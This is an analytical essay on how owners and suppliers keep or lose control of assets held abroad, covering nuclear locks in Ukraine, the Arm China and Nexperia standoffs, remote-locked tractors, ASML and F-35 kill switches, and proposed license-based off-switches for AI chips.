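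But the locks had also helped to form those preferences. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote Ukraine's non-nuclear pledge of 1990, explained that technology and control systems would tie any Ukrainian nuclear force to Russia's. "By being a nuclear power we could not have full independence," he said. Stanislav Shushkevich, the speaker of the Belarusian parliament, told members in 1993 that Belarus could not defend itself with weapons it did not control. If whoever was in the silo could have launched the missiles, Ukraine would have had a nuclear deterrent on its first day as an independent state. Its leaders would then have been deciding whether to give up weapons they could already use, and they might well have chosen differently.

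The dates suggest that the locks alone could not have kept Ukraine from gaining control of the weapons. About 25 months passed between the end of the Soviet Union and the deal of January 1994. If Ukraine had begun work at once and the longest estimate, 18 months, was right, it would have controlled some weapons by the middle of 1993. The warheads stayed in Ukraine for another three years.

An 18-month delay also does not by itself make seizure much less attractive to a patient government. By the same arithmetic as for an oil field, such a government (d = 0.9) would lose only about 15% of the value by waiting, though an impatient one (d = 0.5) would lose about 65%. The delay mattered mostly because it gave others time to respond. Ukraine would have needed many engineers to work on the missiles for months while Russian officers were still in the command system, and there was a good chance that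 someone would notice. Russia could have cut off fuel or attacked, and the United States could have offered more money or imposed sanctions, before Ukraine had a weapon to threaten anyone with.

A lock can therefore delay a host government long enough for other pressure to work, but only if somebody has leverage over that government and is willing to use it before the lock fails. In Ukraine's case, two nuclear powers agreed on the outcome they wanted, and one of them supplied most of Ukraine's fuel. Ukraine was also willing to give up the weapons in return for compensation. A more determined government with a richer economy might have used the same months to finish bypassing the locks.

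### American bombs in Turkey

The United States never relied on locks alone to secure its nuclear weapons in Turkey. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, its missiles there did not yet have coded locks, and Kennedy had his commanders instructed to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without his permission.

The arrangements came under strain again in July 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup backed by the military government of Greece. The United States had nuclear weapons in both Turkey and Greece. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured his British counterpart that the weapons "had been secured". At about this time, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many American tactical weapons abroad still lacked coded locks, ten years after Wiesner had expected the work to be finished. Equipping the rest took about two more years.

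Congress stopped military aid to Turkey in February 1975, and Turkey responded by shutting down most American installations. It left the Incirlik air base open because of the base's role in NATO. According to the National Security Archive's record of a White House meeting that August, General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the places where American nuclear weapons were stored. An American officer who lost contact with the outside had discretion to start shooting. Brown wanted to change this, except during an obvious raid, presumably because a nervous guard could have started a battle with an ally. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then getting the weapons out.

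Turkey did not try to take the bombs. It had no obvious use for a few locked bombs and would have lost its main ally by seizing them, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the locks would have held. The guards and the removal plan did address a weakness that the locks had in Ukraine, where the troops around the missiles gradually went over to the new state. American guards at Incirlik were much less likely to do that, and an attacker would have had to fight them before reaching the locks.

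On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. Some of the rebels operated from Incirlik, and the government arrested the base's Turkish commander. It also cut off outside electricity for about a week, so the Americans ran their part of the base on generators. The bombs remained in their underground vaults. Fifty were still at Incirlik in October 2019, when a dispute over Syria again raised questions about their safety.

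Fifty bombs are few enough to fly out, but Turkey closed the airspace around Incirlik to military flights in the first hours after the coup attempt. For about a day, the United States could not have removed the bombs by air without Turkish permission or a fight.

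## Chip companies whose local units defied their owners

An owner can lose control of a business to its own managers without any military force. The head of Arm China stayed in charge for almost two years after his board voted in 2020 to remove him. In October 2025 the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, stopped following instructions from the Netherlands, and they had not resumed more than a year later.

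### Arm China and the company seal

Arm, a British company owned by SoftBank of Japan, designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it moved its Chinese licensing business into a joint venture, Arm China. Arm kept 49%, and investors led by the Chinese private equity firm Hopu held the rest, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture*.

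On 4 June 2020, Arm China's board voted 7–1 to remove its chairman and chief executive, Allen Wu. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, reports the allegation that Wu had offered customers discounts if they invested in his own firm, Alphatecture. Wu was still running Arm China after the vote, so he could answer the board in the company's name. Arm China said that the board had not convened the meeting correctly and that Wu was still its legal representative, Yicai Global reported at the time.

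Every Chinese company registers a legal representative, a named person who can act for it. It also has a seal, or chop, which banks, officials and customers treat as its signature, so whoever holds the seal can commit the company to a contract. Wu was the legal representative and held both the seal and the business license. A company normally has to stamp its application to change its legal representative, so the directors needed the seal Wu held to replace him.

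Like a cryptographic key with only one copy, the seal works for whoever has it, whatever the board has decided. But a seal works only because officials and banks accept it, so a city government can cancel it and issue another. A computer checks a cryptographic key mathematically, and nobody can order it to accept a replacement for a lost key unless its designers allowed for that.

This took Arm almost 23 months, even though the Chinese investors also wanted Wu out. ZDNet's *Arm’s fired China JV CEO refuses to leave* reported that company representatives could not enter Arm China's premises. The standoff also made it hard for Arm to audit the unit, which it needed to do before selling shares to the public. Arm could have tried cancelling Arm China's license to its designs, but the joint venture was its exclusive sales channel to Chinese licensees, so Arm would have cut off its own income from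 them.

On 29 April 2022, Arm (2022) announced that the board had unanimously appointed two new chief executives and that the authorities in Shenzhen had registered one of them, Renchen Liu, as legal representative. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that the authorities also gave Liu a new seal and business license. Wu disputed the registration and published a letter, apparently signed by 430 employees, saying that the company would continue under him. A week later, Ye (2022) reported that Wu was still refusing to leave, but he could no longer sign for the company, and the new managers took over.

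Arm removed Wu but did not gain control of Arm China. When Arm sold shares to the public in 2023, it warned in its prospectus that neither Arm nor SoftBank controlled the Chinese company, which brought in about a quarter of Arm's revenue.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia makes more than 110 billion simple chips and other components a year, many of them for cars. It was once part of the Dutch electronics company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Wingtech owned the Dutch parent, Nexperia B.V., which owned the factories in China.

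Most of Nexperia's silicon wafers, the discs on which it makes chips, come from its plants in Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips. The largest of these, in Dongguan in southern China, handled about half of the company's volume before the dispute according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025), or about 70% according to the head of the Chinese unit.

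On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before (Taylor Wessing, 2025). For up to a year, Nexperia would need his permission to move assets or technology or to dismiss executives. Karremans told parliament that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder, was moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company of his own and planned to close or shrink the European sites (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He insisted that he had not taken the company over, because he could only block decisions and ordinary production would continue.

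Wingtech saw the order as discrimination against a Chinese investor and could point to the timing as evidence. A day before the order, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Wingtech. Dutch court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to get an exemption.

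The day after the order, several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. On 7 October the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court stresses that a Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

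### Dongguan stops taking orders

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. Two weeks later the unit told its employees to keep following local instructions. It said they could refuse any outside instruction that the unit's legal representative had not authorized, even one sent by Outlook or Teams, according to AFP's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*.

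The two sides disagree about who broke off first. Yang reports in *Nexperia turmoil deepens as Dutch HQ, China arm clash over control* that the Chinese unit claimed headquarters had blocked employees' work accounts and stopped their salaries. The unit promised to pay wages and bonuses itself. The Dutch parent called the claims untrue (TechNode, 2025). Either way, employees in Dongguan now relied on local managers for their wages and had little reason to side with headquarters in Nijmegen.

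To pay the staff, the managers needed money that headquarters couldn't cut off. Nexperia B.V. accused them of taking the Chinese companies' seals, opening unauthorized bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. The seals would let the managers sign contracts and deal with officials, as Wu had done, and the customer payments would let them operate without the parent's money.

Nexperia B.V. stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October. In a letter to customers, Tilger said the plant had not kept to the agreed payment terms (Malay Mail, 2025). The Chinese unit called this claim "completely fabricated" (Cheng, 2025) and said in a public statement that the parent owed it 1 billion yuan, or about $137 million (Caixin Global, 2025). Nexperia B.V. also told customers that it could not guarantee the quality or authenticity of anything the plant had delivered since 13 October. Carmakers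 take such warnings seriously because a faulty part can lead to a recall.

Carmakers were already short of chips because of the export ban. A missing chip that costs a few cents can delay a whole car, and switching to another supplier's takes time because the carmaker has to test the new one. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico in late October. Karremans told parliament that some of Nexperia's customers had halted production.

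On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to restart exports by letting companies apply for exemptions from the Chinese ban. The United States also suspended its ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, although Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how. But the company stayed split. The court's measures remained in force, and the managers in Dongguan still ignored them.

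### Two halves of a production line

The Amsterdam court could replace the chief executive within a week of the directors' request, but it couldn't make anyone in Dongguan ship a chip. The local managers controlled the packaging plant there but depended on wafers from Europe, which carmakers couldn't use until they were cut and packaged. Headquarters couldn't cripple the plant by calling its experts home, as the British had tried at Abadan and the canal company at Suez, because the people who ran the plant lived there.

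Cutting off the wafers did not immediately stop the plant either. Nexperia B.V. estimated in mid-November that the Chinese unit had enough stock for several months, and the unit assured customers it had plenty. Each side used the time to look for substitutes for what the other had.

The Chinese unit began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it had rebuilt a domestic supply chain for 12-inch wafers after 330 days of disruption, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). (The unit seems to have counted from around the date of the Dutch order. Deliveries had stopped about ten months before the announcement.) It said it could now make logic chips and a common kind of power switch entirely in China. That doesn't establish that it could match its earlier volume or product range.

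Nexperia's Dutch side added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, up 9.3% on the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That was roughly three quarters of what the whole group, including China, had averaged per quarter in 2024 (about $515 million).

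Karremans had told parliament that he wanted to preserve the mutual dependence between Europe and Asia because it made supplies more secure, but the dispute gave both sides an urgent reason to end that dependence. Withholding wafers was an effective threat for perhaps a year, and it weakened with each month that they were actually withheld.

The owner of a foreign data center would probably have less to withhold, since installed chips don't need monthly deliveries of wafers. But the local problem would be much the same. A local subsidiary might well employ the technicians, pay the electricity bill and hold the bank accounts. A host government that wanted the site could take it without sending soldiers, by protecting managers who ignored the owner's instructions.

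That protection is the main difference between the two disputes. Wu had a seal, an office and some loyal staff, but lost when the Shenzhen authorities registered somebody else. No Chinese authority has registered replacements for the managers in Dongguan, and the commerce ministry and the local court have both acted against the Dutch side's interests. Staff loyalty is hard to judge in either case, because an employee who wants to keep a job will follow whichever manager seems likely to win, and may sign a letter for the same reason.

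### A court on each side

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept its measures in place and ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management. It found signs that Zhang had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. It also acknowledged that the rift with the Chinese units had opened after the measures it imposed in October. Wingtech objected that the court had not restored its shareholder rights.

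In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and the return of control. In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia B.V. and a sister company, along with stakes in Chinese subsidiaries (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). Nexperia (2026) replied that the measures concerned only entities it had not controlled since October 2025. The freeze took away little Nexperia could still use, though it presumably stopped the company from selling the shares.

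Nexperia B.V. responded in November with a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese subsidiaries. It accused them of building a separate supply chain to compete with it. Wingtech rejects the claim.

The Enterprise Chamber then tried to restrain the Chinese lawsuit directly. On 11 November it ordered Wingtech to withdraw, within seven days, two of its demands in Dongguan: an end to the Dutch investigation and, if the investigation continued, all the shares in Nexperia B.V. free of charge. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal. It argues in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) that the ruling has no effect in China, and warns that anyone who helps to violate the Chinese court's orders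 may be liable there.

The Dutch fines might hurt Wingtech, because it still owns a valuable company in the Netherlands, but they can't be enforced against a manager who stays in Dongguan and keeps no money in Europe. A supplier that does business in both countries is in the hardest position, because obeying one court may mean defying the other.

The officials the Dutch court appointed are asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and giving outsiders control of everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia and say Wingtech and the local managers have in effect already divided it. Tilger said in November that the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

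A parent company normally includes the results of subsidiaries it controls in its own accounts. Nexperia B.V. removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective 1 October 2025, because it had lost actual control of them. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts the company's one-off losses for 2025 at $1.18 billion, including $308 million from removing the subsidiaries.

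## Tractors, chipmaking machines and fighter jets that depend on their makers

Nexperia's head office in the Dutch city of Nijmegen could stop shipping wafers to the Dongguan plant, but it couldn't switch off the plant's machines remotely. Some makers can remotely disable the machines they sell, and others have customers who suspect they can. In 2022 someone remotely locked farm machinery that Russian soldiers had taken from a Ukrainian dealer. The Dutch company ASML can reportedly shut down its chipmaking machines in Taiwan. Iran's American fighter jets had no such switch. They lost American support in 1979, but Iran probably still had a few in working order at the start of 2026.

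### The harvesters that would not start

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over several weeks, soldiers emptied the yard of Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. They began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The harvesters cost $300,000 each. Some of the machines went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the harvesters would not start because somebody had locked them remotely.

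Most of this comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol. A report by the German broadcaster DW gives it some support: Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also stolen, said that its machines had a remote lock too. Accounts differ on who sent the command, with some crediting the dealership and others John Deere.

The lock kept the takers from using the harvesters or selling them in working order, but it didn't return them to the dealer. The takers could still sell them for parts, and the contact had heard that they had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock. It is unclear whether the consultants succeeded. A combine harvester is useful for only a few weeks a year, so a lock that held from May to August would have kept the takers from using the machines for a whole wheat harvest.

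The soldiers also made the harvesters easier to lock by leaving them connected. The machines were still transmitting their position from a village in Chechnya. If the soldiers had removed the antennas before anyone sent the lock command, the harvesters would presumably have started. After so much publicity, the next thieves may well know to do this.

The lock seems to have grown out of VIN-locking, a feature John Deere already used to restrict its own customers, according to *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022). VIN-locking gives only authorized technicians the codes to work on a machine's internal network. Farmers who wanted to do their own repairs resented this, and some in the United States bought pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around it. So people were selling tools for defeating Deere's restrictions years before the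 theft, though these tools may not have worked on a remotely locked harvester.

In August 2022 a hacker known as Sick Codes showed at a conference in Las Vegas that he had bypassed the dealer check on two models of Deere display. Precision Farming Dealer's *What Dealers Should Know About the Latest Deere Display Hack* reports that he did this by altering circuit boards, not remotely. The need for physical access is reassuring for farmers who still have their tractors, but anyone who steals a tractor gains that access.

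### ASML's machines in Taiwan

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on advanced chips. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC buys the most. In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely. American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines if China attacked Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to TechCentral, which carried the full report.

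Nobody is known to have used this switch on a captured machine, and an outsider can't check that it would work. According to the report, it is part of the system ASML uses for servicing and updates. A shutdown command would therefore have to reach a factory in Taiwan from the Netherlands during an invasion, and an invader might cut the island's undersea cables in the first hours. ASML could send the command before the link was cut, but it might not yet be clear that an invasion was coming. About 90% of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a false alarm could be extremely expensive unless ASML could restart the machines quickly. TSMC, whose staff are already on site, reportedly has its own ways to disable the machines.

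EUV machines also need regular upkeep. Each one makes its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second, and the tin gradually dirties the mirrors. Bloomberg's sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, though they didn't say how quickly. A lack of parts could therefore stop the machines even if the cable connection was cut and no executive made a decision during the crisis. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable", which could be true even if nobody shut the machines down remotely.

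Customers like TSMC do some of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts with ASML. If TSMC's engineers stayed and cooperated with an invader, they could still keep the machines running for a while with whatever spare parts the factory had in stock.

The reported switch also covers only the EUV machines. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone whose chips were made with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. China could probably find engineers to run older machines if it captured them. A shutdown also would not stop China from taking an EUV machine apart to study it, which might matter more than running it to a government that expects to spend ten years building its own.

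### Iran's F-14s

Iran bought its F-14 fighters from the United States rather than seizing them. The Shah, who ruled Iran until 1979, was an American ally at the time. The United States had delivered 79 of the planes by 1978, along with training and ten years' worth of spare parts. After the revolution the new government talked about selling the planes back. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979, and President Carter imposed sanctions meant in part to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. In September 1980 Iraq invaded, and Iran suddenly needed the planes.

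The American technicians had gone, and Iran's new regime had purged some of the pilots they had helped train. The regime then brought pilots back to fly and to teach others. Farzin Nadimi, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, says Iran quickly got the F-14s working again and kept 20 to 30 of them operational during the eight-year war with Iraq. Tom Cooper, an Austrian analyst of Middle Eastern air forces, thinks about 10 were operational when war broke out with Israel and the United States in 2026.

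Combat explains only part of the decline. According to The Space Review, Iran counted 16 F-14s lost in the war with Iraq, seven of them in accidents. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* lists eight lost in combat, including one whose crew reportedly defected. If Iran's count is right, it had 63 F-14s left when the war ended and was operating fewer than half of them. Many of the rest had become "hangar queens", planes that mechanics stripped for parts to repair the others.

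Iran found parts elsewhere too. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people while investigating whether thieves had taken F-14 parts from the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* and sent them to Iran. More arrests followed over the next decades. Iranian engineers also copied some components. The United States had delivered only 284 of the 714 Phoenix long-range missiles the Shah ordered for the F-14, and Iran fired almost all of those 284 during the war. When the Phoenixes ran short, Iranian engineers adapted an American ground-launched missile for the plane to carry.

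Russia's airlines could later look worldwide for Boeing and Airbus parts, but only the United States and Iran had ever flown the F-14. When the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them shredded instead of storing them in the desert, to keep parts from reaching Iran.

The embargo had the least effect in 1980, when Iran most needed its F-14s. Its stores were still full of parts, and the F-14 was one of the best fighters in the world. By 2026 a flyable F-14 was not much use in a war. Ward Carroll, a retired naval officer who flew in them for much of the 1980s and 1990s, says one would have no chance against an F-18 or an F-35. Israel said in March 2026 that it had destroyed several on the ground, but Cooper thinks some of those targets were wooden decoys that had stood in the same places for years.

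### The F-35 and the rumor of a kill switch

In March 2025 the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers began asking whether the United States could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said he had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defense ministry said that nobody could block its planes from outside. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, pointed journalists to both statements. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the program said, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin carries the denial on its website under the title *There Is No Kill Switch*. The statement came just after two allies said publicly that they were reconsidering which fighters to buy, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

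An American denial that the F-35 has a kill switch is weak evidence, because the program office would want to reassure its customers either way. But nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and the United States may not need one. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) argues that cutting off support would have the same effect, "albeit maybe not instantly, but soon enough."

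Many of the F-35's electronic units come sealed, and owners have to send them to designated facilities for repair. Smuggled parts would be very hard to find, and the stealth coating needs specialized equipment. The ALIS network, which the newer ODIN is replacing, handles spare parts and maintenance and loads each plane with mission data files. These files hold details of enemy air defenses and help the pilot choose a route around them. A unit in the United States prepares the files for foreign customers, who pay all the costs of this work but may not run independent tests outside the United States.

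An F-35 with old mission data can still take off, but an enemy is more likely to detect it and shoot it down. We can only guess how fast that risk would grow, because the United States has never cut off a country that already had F-35s at home. The closest case is Turkey, which the United States expelled from the program in 2019 for buying Russian air-defense missiles. Turkey had already paid for jets but could not collect them.

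The F-35 is hard to keep flying even with full support. GAO (2026), the US Congress's auditor, found that the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The share for all its missions fell from 38% to 25%. At the 2025 rates, an air force with 40 jets would have about 18 able to fly at least one mission and 10 able to fly all of them on an average day, before any cut in its supply of parts.

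New software seems less urgent than new mission data. The planes kept flying in fiscal 2025 even though the program fielded no new combat capability that year, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Mission data can go out of date whenever an enemy moves or modifies its radars.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, said on the radio that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," as TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* reported. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify this. Tuinman also had a reason to sound confident, since the F-35 is the Netherlands' only fighter. Even if he is right, controlling the software would not give the Netherlands engine parts or up-to-date intelligence about Russian radars.

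Israel negotiated more independence. It is the only foreign operator with a deal to fly its F-35s outside the American network, and it can install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs parts from abroad. Most European countries may have more to worry about than the plane. Justin Bronk, of the British defense institute RUSI, argues that if an air force also relies on the United States for targeting, satellites and munitions, those are bigger problems than its mission data.

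### Commands, updates and spare parts

A maker can send a command to stop the machine, or it can stop sending updates or parts. These work at very different speeds:

| Maker's action | Time until it hurts | If the holder disconnects the machine | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an off command | Seconds or minutes | The command never arrives, but a machine that is already locked stays locked | Alter or replace the locked electronics |
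| Stops updates | Perhaps weeks for mission data, much longer for most software | The machine runs on with old data | Write new software and gather the data independently |
| Stops parts | Weeks to years, depending on wear and stocks | No difference | Strip other machines, smuggle or copy parts |

The off command works fastest but is the easiest to avoid, at least for a seizer who knows about it in advance. Withholding updates takes much longer to have an effect, unless the machine is built to stop without them. Each update then acts as an expiring license, like those proposed for AI chips, and disconnecting the machine hastens the shutdown instead of preventing it.

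Withholding parts is the slowest of the three to take effect for most machines, partly because a holder with many machines can strip some to repair others. Suppose an air force has 100 jets that each need an engine, a radar and a computer. Each part has a 10% chance of failing permanently every year, and no replacements arrive. After five years, about 59 of each part still work (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If mechanics never move parts between jets, a jet can fly only if its own three parts all still work, so about 21 can fly (0.59³ × 100). If mechanics swap parts freely, the number of jets that can fly is limited by the scarcest part. Chance will typically leave slightly fewer than 59 of that part, so about 55 jets can fly.

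Someone who seizes only one machine has no others to take parts from. A maker can also prevent swapping by using software that requires a code before each part works in a different machine. This would worsen the shortage of parts and bring the fleet in the example back down to 21 jets.

How long a holder can keep a machine running depends more on the machine than on the holder's determination. Iran kept F-14s flying for more than 45 years with its original stock, stolen parts and copies. An EUV machine might stop within months, and China has no other supplier. The harvesters are somewhere in between. Their technology is ordinary and tractor mechanics are common, so a harvester might run for years once its electronics are replaced or unlocked.

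An owner who can both shut down a seized machine remotely and withhold spare parts is better protected than one who can do only one of these. The shutdown stops the machine in the early months, when the seizer still has a full stock of parts. By the time the seizer's engineers have defeated the switch, the stock may be low. ASML reportedly can do both, but if its shutdown command failed to arrive in the first hours, the seizer could use the machines until they wore out.

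### The cost to honest owners

Soon after the theft, Cory Doctorow argued in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* that anyone could do to farmers anywhere what John Deere had done to the Russian looters. He thought that even moderately skilled hackers might get hold of the tool for disabling tractors. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, disagreed because he thought attackers would first have to break into one of the large manufacturers and then attack farm by farm. He was also glad that owners could track and disable stolen machines. If Fulton is right, ordinary hackers are less of a threat, but a farmer's safety depends on the manufacturer's security and on whoever can give the manufacturer orders.

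Ukraine's army was in this position in October 2026. It relies on Starshield, a military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, to control drones and connect vehicles on the move. On the night of 13 October, without warning, new restrictions stopped terminals from holding a connection above about 160 kilometers an hour. A drone chasing a Russian attack aircraft has to fly faster than that. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.

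The soldiers had lawful custody of every terminal but could not use them, because a terminal needs a satellite service that someone else controls. A harvester, by contrast, can run without its maker once somebody removes the lock.

Ukrainian officials had to ask SpaceX and its partners what had caused the limits, and a customer can't easily bargain over limits without knowing who controls them. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for its explanation. *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, suggested such restrictions were up to the US military and ultimately President Trump, who denied ordering them.

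Using a switch can also lose the holder sales to other customers. Kauffmann, a Canadian commentator, took the episode as a warning against buying the F-35, which is made by a different company. Allies had already begun to reconsider the plane in 2025 over a switch that probably doesn't exist. The risk of losing sales may restrain a supplier, but it would matter less to a government willing to lose them.

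On 24 October, Ukraine's defense minister said the army had full use of the links again, with stable connections at more than 250 miles an hour, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Ukraine said the speed limits were back, according to SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026).

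## Locks built into AI chips

A Starshield terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, but an installed AI chip needs little from outside the building except electricity. If partners want the chips in a seized data center to stop working, someone has to design a lock, years before the seizure, that makes the chips depend on remote approval. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) describes the circuits for such a lock, which exists only as a design.

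### A license for every circuit

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block works independently and repeats the same steps:

1. It creates a random number 128 bits long, which the chip's owner passes on to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
2. The authorizer signs a license for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature. If it is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
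4. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero, it stops the part of the chip it controls.

The random number keeps anyone from using a license twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licenses. Even then, the chance that a new number matched an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Each block controls a small component that the chip needs in order to work. This component might be a switch that sends data left if the first digit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops working, the chip misroutes the data and the calculation comes out wrong.

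The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. Someone who seizes the chips and unplugs them to move them therefore needs new licenses before the chips will run, but someone who keeps them powered on in the building can use up whatever allowance is left. After a blackout, honest operators also can't run any of their chips until the authorizer issues new licenses.

Petrie also imagines licenses that cover only particular model weights or approved tasks. Someone who seized chips with such a license could presumably use the remaining allowance to run the model already in use, but not to train a new one.

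The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, so the whole block has roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight limit. Experience with payment cards suggests that protecting such small circuits takes extra space, power and design work. But blocks four times as large would still use only about 2% of an H100's transistors, so space alone is unlikely to rule the design out.

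### Why thousands of blocks

A defender usually has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie tries to reverse this by putting many locks on different parts of a chip. Someone who seizes a chip with a single lock has a working chip once they defeat that lock. If the chip has 10,000 locks, defeating one gains them almost nothing, because the other 9,999 still stop the calculation.

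Petrie writes in one place that someone who seized a chip would have to defeat every block, and in another that defeating a majority would be enough. It is safer to assume that a majority is enough, because a chip with some dead circuits might still be useful.

If the seizer had to bypass 5,000 blocks on each chip, and each bypass had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip, only 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the chips, or about 67 out of 10,000, would survive. At one minute per block, each chip would take three and a half days, and a hundred machines running around the clock would need almost a year to get through 10,000 chips. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because nobody has built the chip.

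The arithmetic also holds only if each block has to be unlocked separately. A design flaw common to all the blocks, or a stolen signing key, would unlock them all at once. Adding more blocks makes the physical work harder but doesn't protect against either of these.

Petrie mainly considers an attacker that is a secret project with about a billion dollars and no state backing, trying to unlock large numbers of chips without being noticed. Defending against a state that has the chips and works on them openly is harder, and Petrie treats it as the more ambitious goal. Any host government that seized a data center would be in this second group. It would not need secrecy, and it might employ people who had helped design or make the chips.

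### Firmware locks and guard processors

A license check could instead go into the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Petrie proposed this in earlier work as the fastest route to an off-switch, because it would use security hardware that chips already have. RAND, an American research organization, has described a version in which an expired license cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance. Someone who seized 10,000 of these chips would have the equivalent of 100 once the licenses expired. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

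A drawback of firmware locks is that a single check protects the whole chip. Someone who seizes the chips and bypasses the check on one may be able to use the same method on the others.

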